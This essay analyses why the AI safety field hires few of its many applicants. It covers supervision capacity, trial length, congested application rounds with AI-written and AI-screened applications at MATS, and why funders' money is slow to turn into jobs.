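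Whether shorter trials find better people depends on how much less they reveal about each candidate. Suppose employers want 20 people and can try either 100 for 12 weeks or 300 for four. If performance follows a bell curve and the two groups are equally good on average, the short trials do better only if their results correlate with later performance at least 72% as strongly as those of the long trials. If employers could try 450 people for four weeks, the correlation would need to be only about two-thirds as strong. In practice, the extra candidates would probably be somewhat weaker, since programmes already take the applicants who look best.

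Short trials might also attract people with jobs, who can take four weeks' leave more easily than three months. But few fellows would finish a paper in four weeks, and without one, only the organisation that ran the trial would know how good they were. That gives the organisation more reason to pay for the trial, but gives other employers little help in deciding whom to hire.

Other hiring managers had the opposite complaint, that even three months can be too short to judge how independently someone works. A longer trial would help, and so would a different kind. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas to fellows, who choose one and shape it with them. A fellow can do excellent work on such a project without showing whether they could have come up with the idea themselves.

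A programme could combine a short stage with a longer one. A 12-week fellowship for 100 people uses 1,200 weeks of places, which would also cover four weeks for 150 people and another 12 weeks for the best 50. In the longer stage, each fellow could choose their own question and work on it for a month with little help. Some fellows who would have done well with a mentor would struggle alone, but an employer with time to supervise them might still want them.

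## How supervision limits the number of hires

Few employers have time to supervise new hires, according to MATS Research. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman held 23 interviews for the organisation with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks and government bodies. He concluded that technical organisations have too few senior people to supervise others. Each senior person can guide only a few juniors before quality suffers, so even organisations with money hire very few. They prefer people who can choose their own research questions and be useful straight away.

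*Think twice before talking about talent gaps* (2018) reports that several organisations in that year's 80,000 Hours survey said they were not short of money or skilled people. It suggests that they may have lacked management capacity instead.

Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees mentioned supervision. MATS chose the organisations according to its own view of the field, and few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS also trains the juniors these employers reject, so it would probably rather hear that employers lack supervisors than that its fellows aren't good enough. The explanation also doesn't fit some of the larger organisations, which had people free to supervise newcomers but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount.

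### What employers said in 2024

MATS Research held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, partly to check the common claim that a lack of research leaders was the field's main bottleneck. It found the claim only partly true. Teams of fewer than ten usually had a founder with plenty of ideas and enough management skill, but they lacked money. The need for people to manage staff and projects became strong at around 20 employees.

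Several growing organisations wanted a manager with strong research vision, but had noticed that people with such vision tended to be worse at compromise. Because existing leaders could supply the vision, the organisations gave priority to candidates who worked well with others.

In the 2025 interviews, organisations described a more general shortage of supervisors. MATS doesn't say how many of the same organisations took part both times, so the difference may be partly due to which ones answered.

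### How many juniors the field can take

Suppose the field has 100 supervisors, each of whom can guide two juniors at a time, and each junior needs guidance for two years. Half of the 200 places then open up each year, so the field can take in 100 juniors a year. If the number of applicants rises from 1,000 to 10,000 a year, the number rejected rises from 900 to 9,900.

If 30% of the juniors later become supervisors, each year's intake eventually adds 30 supervisors. Capacity can therefore grow by at most 30% a year, and if 10% of supervisors leave each year, by only 20%. In general,

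yearly growth = (juniors per supervisor ÷ years of guidance) × share who later supervise − share of supervisors who leave

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Juniors taken in during the first year | Yearly growth | Yearly intake after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | About 250 |
| Ten times as many people apply | 100 | 20% | About 250 |
| The field hires 50 supervisors from outside, once | 150 | 20% | About 370 |
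| No supervisors leave | 100 | 30% | About 370 |
| 45% of juniors later supervise | 100 | 35% | About 450 |
| Each supervisor guides three juniors | 150 | 35% | About 670 |

The number of juniors per supervisor matters most because increasing it raises both the current intake and the number of future supervisors. Cutting the period of guidance from 24 months to 16 would have the same effect. But if a third junior meant less attention for each, and only 20% of them became supervisors, growth would fall back to 20%.

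Even these growth rates are too high, because a junior who starts today can't supervise anyone for at least two years. With that delay, the 30% growth rate, which doesn't account for departures, falls to about 26%. If juniors need another two years of experience before they supervise, it falls to about 19%.

The field had about 600 technical staff in 2025, according to the most detailed public count. If a third of them could supervise juniors on the terms in the example, the field would have room for 200 new juniors a year. But 2,000 to 2,500 people may finish research fellowships in 2026, and most of them would not find a supervised research job in the field even if the true number of supervisors were twice as high.

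However, the same count implies that the whole field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, faster than any rate in the table. Some of the growth was in jobs outside research. Employers can also grow faster than the example allows if they hire people who need little guidance, which Teichman says they try to do.

### What a new hire costs the team

A new researcher takes up colleagues' time with questions, meetings and work that someone has to check. Suppose a junior needs five hours a week from a senior researcher whose time is worth three times as much per hour. Those five hours are worth 15 of the junior's. If only ten of the junior's 40 hours a week produce anything usable in the first few months, the team gets less done than before, even if the junior works for free. 80,000 Hours pointed out that senior staff also have work that nobody else in the organisation can do, such as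 making grants or meeting government officials.

Coordination also gets harder as a team grows. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people who might misunderstand or fall out with each other, and a team of 20 contains 190. 80,000 Hours suggested that some organisations therefore limit how fast they grow. An organisation of 20 that limits its growth to 30% a year can add six people in that year, so it will turn down the seventh-best applicant even if that person would do the job well.

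This may also be one reason employers want knowledge of the field in jobs that don't seem to need it. A reader of the 80,000 Hours article suspected that operations staff who already have that knowledge need less management than able professionals from outside the field.

### How fast teams have grown

Small teams have grown quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. Longview assigned six of the ten to AI and four to nuclear risks. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) writes that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had tripled in the past year. Its yearly grants had risen from $40 million to over $140 million, and Mendel thought their quality had stayed about the same.

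*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that teams might not be able to grow faster than this without losing quality, but calls that a guess. Kairos has since doubled in six months and plans to double again in the next six, which would be faster than either.

These rates are a poor guide to how fast larger organisations can grow. Mendel's team had only three grant investigators after it tripled, and Kairos had three employees until spring 2026. When Longview grew from four grantmakers to ten, it added one and a half newcomers for each existing grantmaker, which is manageable if all four can supervise. An organisation of 60 where only one person in five can supervise two new hires has room for 24 newcomers, or 40% growth.

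Some better-established organisations are now trying to grow just as fast. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with the help of a three-year, $68 million grant, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It is too early to know how well Epoch will absorb the new staff.

### Why organisations don't train more managers

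If supervision is the limit, organisations with money should spend it on managers, as the job-seeker in the 2026 EA Forum discussion argued. In reply to a reader from Anthropic, MATS Research estimated that each manager lets an organisation take on five to ten more researchers, if it can find them. Many of the people MATS interviewed in 2024 wanted something like 50 researchers who could run experiments and ten people to manage them. On those figures, ten empty management posts could keep 50 to 100 researchers from being hired.

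Few people in the field want to manage. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) observes that people who come to AI safety to do good generally want to do research themselves. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that people compete to lead in corporations and political parties because leaders gain status and pay, but leading an AI safety organisation often brings little that a researcher doesn't already have.

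People who agree to manage may not be good at it, because skill at research doesn't make someone good at strategy or at handling people. An organisation that promotes its best researcher may lose a lot of research and still end up with a poor manager. Training managers also takes time, some of it from experienced managers who are already overstretched.

These replies explain why organisations can't add managers quickly, but they are less convincing over several years. An organisation could pay managers more than researchers, which would help with the lack of reward. It could also promote people who are good with others but only competent at research. MATS Research says many organisations promote managers from staff who have been there for more than a year. About 18 months passed between its two rounds of interviews, which is long enough to train some adequate managers, though the field's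 growth will have increased the need for them.

Organisations could also hire managers from outside the field. In 2024 MATS Research thought that management skills were plentiful there, and that organisations often did well with managers who had little experience of AI safety. But the reader from Anthropic, who worked on interpretability, said that a lack of managers was likely to limit the team's growth. The team wanted a good manager of people and projects who had also worked in research or engineering and was enthusiastic about its research agenda. MATS replied that Anthropic would probably relax these requirements if the shortage became serious enough, and noted that Google DeepMind has people managers who are separate from its research leads. Employers therefore create part of the shortage when they want one person to both manage people and lead research.

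Coefficient Giving can take on only so many early-career grantmakers before it needs more experienced people to manage them, according to a team leader there who commented in the discussion of its recruitment notice, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). The organisation has since reduced the checks on each grant, and a typical one now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This leaves senior staff more time for other work, including supervision, though more bad grants may get through.

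### Research managers

Supervisors can also save time by handing part of the job to someone else. At MATS, mentors by default meet each fellow for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the research, according to *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*. A research manager helps with everything else, such as keeping to goals, settling conflicts and applying for jobs.

MATS fellows estimate that a research manager's help lets them get 18% more done. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, suggests in MATS Research's account of the job that a manager has six fellows. The total gain would then be 6 × 18% = 108%, or slightly more than the work of one extra fellow. Filan calls the fellows' estimate plausible but not obviously right. One former fellow put their own gain at more than 100%.

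Even if the 18% is accurate, it measures how much more fellows get done, and a research manager raises the field's intake only if mentors use the time they save to guide more people. It is also unclear how many fellows one research manager can support. MATS's job advertisement *Senior Research Manager* describes teams that support 20 to 64 fellows. Each manager on a team of four would therefore support five to 16 fellows.

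People disagree about who can be a research manager. 80,000 Hours says that experienced project managers, people managers and executive coaches can be excellent at the job if they have some familiarity with AI safety research. MATS Research says the job calls for research experience and relevant technical knowledge, and that research managers often have advanced degrees in technical subjects. If MATS is right, the job draws on the same people as research, which would explain why it is hard to fill.

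*Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* proposes that researchers without a permanent job spend about three months as research managers on a fellowship. They would work with five mentors and 15 to 20 fellows, and learn how several research groups run. But they would make no progress on their own research, and managing others can be emotionally tiring.

Research managers are only a partial remedy because someone still has to judge whether a research question is worth asking. Those at MATS support fellows rather than employees. If they help fellowships train more people but employers have no more supervisors than before, even more people will compete for the same number of jobs.

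### AI tools and junior work

Junior engineers who use AI agents may produce more work for their supervisors to check. Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that AI tools had completely changed how they worked within three years, and teams are moving towards agents that write whole software features by themselves. MATS Research reports that senior engineers get much more out of these tools because they notice badly designed code and can say how to fix it. Juniors often accept bad code, and someone has to rewrite it later.

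The organisations Teichman interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose good research questions, make strategic judgements and direct AI systems. But in late 2025, technical organisations still strongly preferred researchers who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. Forecasts in the 2024 interviews had differed. MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 report held up, though a reply to a reader's question said its broad categories still seemed sound.

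80,000 Hours also expects AI to increase the need for experienced managers, who can check AI output and coordinate people with AI systems. But its article mainly reports the views of Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS and helped edit Teichman's report, so it provides only weak independent support. Neither source measures how AI tools have changed the number of juniors that AI safety organisations hire.

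Coefficient Giving wrote in a May 2026 recruitment notice that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two. If they are right, a junior who starts two years of training now may finish after AI has taken over the work.

If they are wrong, employers that hire fewer juniors in the meantime will have fewer supervisors later. If checking AI output took so much time that each supervisor in the earlier example could guide only one junior, the field would take in 50 juniors a year instead of 100, and its capacity would grow by 5% a year instead of 20%.

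## How mass applications make selection worse

Someone who expects a 2% chance at each opening has good reason to apply for many. If most applicants do this, each employer receives more applications and has less time to review each one. Hurried reviewers make more mistakes, or favour people whose names or referees they recognise. Good applicants without connections then face lower odds, so they apply more widely. Economists call a market congested when people in it have more applications or offers than they have time to assess.

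Applying more widely can improve one person's chances, but not everyone's at once. In the earlier example with 1,000 people and 100 jobs, if everyone sends 25 applications instead of five, employers have five times as many to read but hire no more people.

Suppose an employer has 50 hours to read applications. It can spend half an hour on each of 100 applicants, but only three minutes on each of 1,000. If a half-hour reading has a validity of 0.4, the top scorer among the 100 should perform about 1.0 standard deviation above average. If a three-minute reading has a validity of only 0.2, the top scorer among the 1,000 should perform about 0.65 standard deviations above average. The larger pool produces a better hire only if the validity of the three-minute reading is above about 0.31.

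Employers can avoid some of this by reading in stages. The same employer could skim all 1,000 applications for a minute each and still have 20 minutes for each of the 100 that look best. This works well if most applications are clearly weak, but a one-minute reading can't show which of several hundred serious candidates are strongest.

Nobody seems to have measured how long AI safety reviewers spend on each application. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that reviewers have very little time at fellowships with thousands of applicants, which may lower the quality of selection. Familiar names may also help applicants. The unsigned analysis of MATS applications found that references from AI safety organisations were more closely linked to a mentor's choice than other references, but added little to predictions of how fellows later performed. Referees from these organisations may still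 be better judges than most.

### Why low odds don't stop people applying

Pivotal's calculator shows why applying can make sense even when the odds are poor. For its hypothetical undergraduate, a 3.5% chance of gaining £12,500 is worth £437.50, more than five times the £80 cost of applying. Applying would remain worthwhile until the chance fell to about 0.6%. A fellowship with 38 places would need nearly 6,000 applicants for the odds to fall that low, compared with about 1,100 for a 3.5% chance.

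The calculation leaves out the effect on everyone else. If all applicants have the same chance, the undergraduate's 3.5% chance of a place lowers the other applicants' combined chances by 3.5 percentage points. The fellowship has another application to read, and gains only if the undergraduate is better than whoever would otherwise have got the place.

In *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, Horton and Vasserman argue that job-seekers usually apply too much because they ignore the burden their applications place on other people. They argue that job-seekers also ignore how much an employer gains from a good match, which could make good candidates apply too little, as Pivotal worried.

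### How much time a round takes

yeedrag logged 22 hours on an application to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. ERA took only three and a half hours, because it asked for two hours of work before its first cut and then held two short interviews.

Combining yeedrag's hours with the unconfirmed MATS figures for summer 2026 gives a rough total for one round. The times for mentors and staff are guesses.

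| Who | Task | Number | Time each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | General form | 2,203 | 4 hours | 8,812 |
| Applicants | Coding test | 1,991 | 2 hours | 3,982 |
| Applicants | Applications to mentors | 804 | 13 hours | 10,452 |
| Applicants | Work test or interview | 519 | 3 hours | 1,557 |
| Mentors | Reading applications | 9,143 | 5 minutes | 762 |
| Mentors | Marking tests and interviewing | 519 | 1 hour | 519 |
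| Staff | Checking the automated scores | 1,991 | 10 minutes | 332 |

Applicants spend 94% of the roughly 26,400 total hours. The total comes to about 210 hours, or more than five weeks of full-time work, for each of the 126 offers of a 12-week fellowship. If the typical applicant worked twice as fast as yeedrag, the total would be about 14,000 hours. Applicants can also reuse some of the work, since other fellowships asked yeedrag similar questions and yeedrag mostly pasted in answers written for MATS.

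The summer 2026 round was the first in which MATS reviewed applications centrally before people applied to mentors. In the previous round, one applicant, yeedrag, had written to mentors before any cut. If all 2,203 applicants had done the same in 2026, at 13 hours each, they would have spent another 18,000 hours. The central review saved that time, but its automated scoring eliminated many people before a mentor saw them.

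Mentors still had many applications to read. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* (2026), another page of the MATS analysis, covers 46 mentors or mentor groups, who each received about 200 applications and ranked five or six people. The one with the most applications received 396 and ranked five people. Reading all 396 at five minutes each would take 33 hours.

Large rounds can also lead to administrative mistakes. SPAR told yeedrag that they had been rejected from every project, although two mentors had wanted to accept them. It corrected the mistake only after the mentors got in touch and yeedrag contacted the organisers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI accidentally invited every applicant for its internship to the next stage, then rejected many of them an hour later.

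### What AI-written applications reveal

A tailored application letter used to show that the applicant had put in effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short online jobs. Their data cover 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They used a language model to score how closely each application matched the job description, and measured effort by the time between opening a job's page and applying.

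Before ChatGPT, tailoring a cover letter to the job by one standard deviation more improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Employers had reason to value tailored letters, because workers who wrote them had put in more effort and were more likely to finish the job successfully. After ChatGPT came out, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job successfully. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

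Applications per job rose from 29 to 63. The share of jobs filled hardly changed, so each application became less than half as likely to succeed. Most of the increase came from a 46% rise in the number of workers and a 17% fall in the number of jobs. The average worker sent only 23% more applications, so the congestion loop explains less of the increase than it appears to.

To estimate who loses when cover letters reveal nothing, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated hiring without letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, though nobody observed such a shift directly. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also used data from Freelancer.com, found that cover letters had become less informative but found no evidence of a change in overall hiring or wages.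 Both findings could be true, because employers can hire as many people as before but choose less able ones.

The effect may be a different size in AI safety. In the simulation, employers who could no longer judge letters relied more on price, which worked against abler workers because they tended to charge more. AI safety employers usually set the salary themselves, and many use work tests. Freelancer.com's employers lost almost nothing overall because they paid less for weaker workers, but an employer with a fixed salary would not get that saving.

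*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters valued good human-written letters more highly when they learned that applicants were using AI.

### AI-written applications to MATS

MATS checked its summer 2026 applications with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%, according to *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* (2026). On the question that most applicants had to answer, mentors eventually ranked 5.1% of those whose answer was flagged, compared with 9.7% of the others.

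The gap may reflect a penalty for using AI, or the applicants who used it may have been weaker. It was smaller among applicants who reached the mentors. Pangram can also make mistakes, particularly with people who use AI to correct their English, so rejecting everyone it flags would be unfair. The analysis suggests telling applicants clearly what help they may use.

Work tests done at home have the same weakness as letters. According to the summary of the MATS checks, people who cheated on a test of research judgement got high scores, but mentors rarely ranked them. Mentors therefore seem to have caught much of the cheating, though this evidence covers only the cheaters MATS identified.

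### Screening with AI

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that staff of AI safety programmes are usually very sceptical of using AI to review CVs, except sometimes to reject the most obvious mismatches. MATS has gone much further, using language models to screen and score applicants and to advise mentors on them.

The model's advice saved mentors little reading because it recommended 91% of the applications they received. Those included 251 of the 257 applications (98%) that led to a ranking. Rejecting 9% at random would have kept about 91% of the 257, so the model was only a modest improvement, though the MATS analysis calls the model's rejections highly accurate. If mentors had read only the most strongly recommended applications, they would have cut their reading by more than three-quarters but missed over half of the people they ranked. Mentors also saw the model's advice before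 deciding, which may have made it look more accurate.

*Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* (2026) compared human reviewers' scores with counts of skills that a language model had extracted from CVs. In this small comparison, the reviewers' scores accounted for 16% and 18% of the variation in mentors' evaluations of two earlier cohorts. The skill counts accounted for about 5% and 6%, hardly more than chance would produce in groups this small. The comparison left out most of the scoring that MATS used in 2026, so it tested a much simpler system.

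A randomised trial gives AI screening stronger support. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) worked with a non-profit in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach in poor rural schools. For each of 697 applicants, they chose at random whether to count the grade given by a person, an AI model or a person with AI advice. Different assessors, who did not know which grade had counted, then judged candidates in person.

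Using only the AI grade raised the share of applicants hired by about 11 percentage points, or 73%. Giving human graders the AI's advice did not significantly help, partly because they often overrode it. About 60% of applicants had used AI to write their essays. Graders at first gave those essays much higher marks, then grew more sceptical as they read more of them.

Some of the gain could have come from leniency. The organisation interviewed anyone whose essays scored at least 18 points, and it invited 71% of the applicants in the trial, compared with about half in a typical year. If the AI marked more generously, more of its candidates had the chance to impress the interviewers. Generous marking would still be useful to an organisation with empty places, but it would not show that AI is better at telling good applicants from bad ones.

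### Sharing applications and candidates

A common application would save people from filling in similar forms. Astra, for example, let one applicant, yeedrag, reuse the references and coding score from MATS. But people send more applications when applying is easier. At MATS, one general form leads to many mentors, and applicants who reached the mentor stage applied to almost nine each. A common form therefore does little to reduce congestion unless employers also share the reviewing.

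Shared reviewing also has a drawback, because one mistaken review can lead every employer to reject a good applicant. Suppose five employers would each wrongly reject a good applicant 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The applicant has a 92% chance that at least one accepts them. If all five rely on a single review of the same quality, the chance falls to 40%. Employers can keep some of the benefit of separate opinions by sharing test scores and references but making their own decisions.

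Passing strong runners-up to other employers avoids this problem, because a rejection by one employer does not count against the person elsewhere. This already happens informally within MATS, where yeedrag received a work test from a mentor they had not applied to. But it reduces the number of applications only if employers contact runners-up before they advertise. Otherwise they have the same applications to read, plus a list of referrals.

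### Caps and signals

A limit on applications would directly reduce the load. Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024), in *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, tested a soft limit in an online job market. Some openings stopped accepting applications after a certain number unless the employer clicked a button to allow more. They concluded that some openings receive far too many applications and that the limit helped. It barely inconveniences employers who want more candidates, but it favours people who see the advertisement early.

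MATS could instead limit how many mentors each person applies to. *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* (2026) gives the following figures, where "quality score" is MATS's overall score for an applicant.

| Mentors applied to | Average quality score | People ranked by a mentor | Average number of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1.3 | 12 of 219 (5%) | 1.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 1.4 | 46 of 246 (19%) | 3.9 |
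| 6 to 10 | 2.1 | 51 of 292 (17%) | 7.8 |
| 11 to 15 | 2.3 | 38 of 142 (27%) | 12.3 |
| 16 to 20 | 2.7 | 23 of 78 (29%) | 18.1 |
| More than 20 | 2.5 | 19 of 82 (23%) | 26.5 |

The analysis concludes that applying widely helps little, because strong applicants also apply to more mentors. Its own statistical model does not support this. With both factors included, the number of applications has a larger coefficient (0.28) than the quality score (0.19). Applying widely may itself help, or applicants who do it may have strengths that the score doesn't measure.

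According to the analysis, there is also little need for a limit, but judging by the table, a maximum of ten applications per person would have removed about a quarter of the applications and affected only 29% of the applicants. A much lower limit might prevent good matches, because according to MATS's matching figures, 24 of the 108 people who accepted places joined a mentor they had ranked fourth or lower.

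Preference signals are a milder limit. The American Economic Association lets each economist looking for a job tell up to two employers that they are especially interested. In the example with 1,000 people, 100 jobs and 25 applications each, an employer would receive 250 applications, but on average only 20 would come with a signal. Applicants can use AI to write any number of enthusiastic letters, but they still get only two signals. Signals would probably help fellowships most, because their best applicants often have several offers. They would help less with an ordinary job that nearly every applicant would gladly take.

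Publishing the number of applicants so far can backfire, though it seems an even easier remedy. In experiments on a large job board, this information steered people towards less crowded vacancies but also increased the total number of applications (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026, *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*).

### Drawing lots

When reviewers can't reliably rank the applicants who meet a reasonable standard, an employer could choose among them by lottery. Suppose a fellowship has 1,000 applicants, 30 places and an assessment with a validity of 0.4. Choosing 30 at random from the top 100, instead of taking the top 30, would lower the fellows' expected performance by about 0.2 standard deviations. But the programme could skip later interviews and work tests for those 100 people, and nobody would gain from knowing a reviewer. The loss would be larger if those later stages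 would have revealed a good deal about the applicants' ability.

Choosing by lottery among applicants who meet a set standard makes more sense for a fellowship with many similar places than for hiring a head of operations, where one poor choice can hold up a whole organisation. A lottery could also attract more applications, since someone who barely meets the standard would have the same chance as the strongest candidate. No AI safety programme seems to have published a trial of such a lottery.

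## Why available money does not turn into jobs

Better selection would allocate the existing places more sensibly but would not add any. Adding jobs takes money, and the field now has a lot of it, but funding can stall at any of several steps before it pays a salary. A funder has to find a proposal, judge it, trust the person in charge and accept that the project may fail. The organisation then has to define a post, find someone to fill it and find someone to manage them.

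### How much money there is

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest of the field's funders, gave these estimates in August 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
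| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |

The digest also lists four smaller funders that each give about $10 million a year or less. The combined total rises from about $550 million in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026, while Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three-quarters to 56%. These figures are rough. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure covers only the grants it published, Longview's 2026 figure is twice its total for the first half of the year, and some money may be counted twice because funders also give to each other.

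If a post costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $1.8 billion would pay for 6,000 posts for a year, more than five times the 1,100 people in the most detailed count of the field. Funders also intend some of the money for computing and fellowships. Even so, a general lack of money can't explain why so many capable people are looking for work.

Some kinds of work can still be short of money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that Coefficient Giving cannot support whole groups of projects because of constraints on its positioning, so those projects depend on smaller funders. An Anthropic employee argued on the EA Forum that research charities had plenty of money while groups that lobby for legislation were still short of it.

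Much more money may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American giving for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would exceed the total that the funders above expect to give in 2026. Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027.

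Funding that depends on share prices is an unreliable basis for permanent jobs. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that some of the field's main donors are also heavily exposed to AI. One commenter thought a 10% chance was, if anything, too low. An organisation that takes this risk seriously might prefer a fixed-term fellowship to a permanent post, even if it already has the money.

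### Whether funders can judge what they could fund

In 2019 a writer on the EA Forum argued that effective altruism was "vetting-constrained". The movement had billions of dollars and plenty of capable people who could not find work in it. The writer guessed that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to hire these people, but funders had too few staff to judge which organisations deserved funding. High standards might also explain some of the rejections.

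The writer's evidence was a few anecdotes. One funder interviewed a start-up, then said that it relied more on references because it lacked the expertise to assess such a project. Another start-up approached at least four funders, but three deferred to a fourth, which kept postponing its decision.

By contrast, the fund that Denise Melchin managed, which supported projects to build up the EA movement, received far fewer applications than it expected and had time to review more. It funded about a quarter of them, and she was fairly confident that about half were not good enough. She thought that new projects mainly lacked mentoring and that funders needed to seek projects out. A year later, the fund still received only about 12 applications per round.

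Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought the writer was partly right. Funders had already picked some of the easier projects, and each new one took more work. An applicant might have only a vague idea, an inexperienced team or a plan that didn't fit the funder's goals, and someone had to help reshape the project, which took longer than accepting or rejecting it. She wanted more experienced grantmakers and more mentors for new projects.

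The later evidence about AI safety is closest to Zabel's view. In Coefficient Giving's May 2026 recruitment notice, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser says that many critical gaps remain for which the funder hasn't had good applications. His team therefore spends more time identifying missing projects, recruiting founders and helping them start, and it closed an open call for proposals to free up staff for this work. Melchin's point about weak supply seems to hold here. But Julian Hazell, the former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, has described promising proposals that waited or failed because nobody had time to assess them, so a lack of staff time for vetting remains part of the problem.

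Melchin, Zabel, Muehlhauser and Hazell have all worked as funders, and funders tend to notice their own lack of time. A sceptical reader of the notice observed that almost everyone thinks they need more capacity. If money is plentiful and good applicants are few, the reader argued, more grantmakers will help only if they can create good projects, and Coefficient Giving has published little evidence of how often that works. Berger does cite one encouraging case, a $250,000 grant his organisation made in 2019 to a student side project that later became MATS.

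### Why the money waits

Hazell estimated that the field's 30 to 60 grantmakers together directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the 2026 total reaches $1.8 billion, each grantmaker would direct an average of $30 million to $60 million.

The amount a grantmaker can award in a year depends on the kind of grant. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,500 hours a year for investigations, and that renewing a $2 million grant to a familiar organisation takes 30 hours, while shaping a new $500,000 project takes 150. The grantmaker could award $100 million a year in renewals, but only $5 million to new projects. These numbers are invented, but Muehlhauser confirms that creating new projects takes far more staff time per dollar. Legal and administrative work also grows more with the number of grants than with their size, as a reader of the notice pointed out. A busy funder therefore has good reason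 to favour large grants to organisations it already knows, which can leave a start-up with no money to hire anyone.

Another reader doubted that grantmakers were scarce. Assuming about 1,400 people in the field and 50 grantmakers, the reader calculated that there were only 28 people per grantmaker, about as many as work at three organisations of ordinary size. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the people who matter are those who could be working in AI safety if funded. This is a fair reply, but nobody knows how many such people there are. The reader also argued that if there is so much spare money, some grantmakers should perhaps leave to run projects themselves.

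The blogger Scott Alexander objected more concretely, naming five organisations, including METR, MATS and Apollo Research, that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he has sometimes worked, temporarily hires people who know the community to investigate for a month or two, then directs millions of dollars on their advice. He asked why, if this works, Coefficient Giving can't do the same.

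Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It may want other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving. Its extra spending may do some good, but less than the money could do elsewhere. It may have found new ways to spend money soon after its last grant, or it may be waiting for a review. More grantmakers would help with the last two problems but do little about the first two. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five organisations, most of them within the past year.

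Funders' caution is also reasonable, because a grant can do harm. One reader cited Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI as a grant that looks bad in hindsight. Short investigations by part-time advisers might be enough for a well-known organisation but miss problems with an unknown one.

### Why grantmakers are hard to hire

Coefficient Giving's own recruitment shows the same shortage and surplus. Muehlhauser writes that its hiring rounds often end with fewer hires than planned, and that when a strong candidate declines, the role often stays empty. In May 2026 the organisation extended its deadline because it had too few applications. A month later, an applicant posted a rejection email that put the number of applications at more than 1,500. The email covered several roles, in biosecurity as well as AI, and nobody has published how many people the organisation hired.

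According to the email, successful applicants had already engaged with the field, proposed good projects to fund, and reasoned clearly about uncertainty in a short written test. Hazell commented that many bright, committed people lack some of the traits a grantmaker needs. The generalist jobs have a similar problem, since hundreds of people apply and almost nobody meets every requirement. Funders also recruit from the same people that research and policy organisations want as managers.

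When a reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire the runner-up, Muehlhauser said it sometimes does, but many hiring rounds end with too few people above its bar. It keeps the bar high partly because managers have little time. Other readers found this hard to reconcile with the claim that each missing grantmaker leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

Whether a funder should hire a second-choice grantmaker or wait for a better one depends on how much value the money loses by waiting. Suppose the second choice would direct $30 million a year to grants that do 20% less good per dollar than a first choice's would. Hiring them loses the equivalent of $6 million. If the alternative is to wait a year for a better grantmaker, and the delay reduces the good the money does by 10%, waiting loses only $3 million. If the delay reduces it by 50%, waiting loses $15 million, and the funder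 should hire the second choice.

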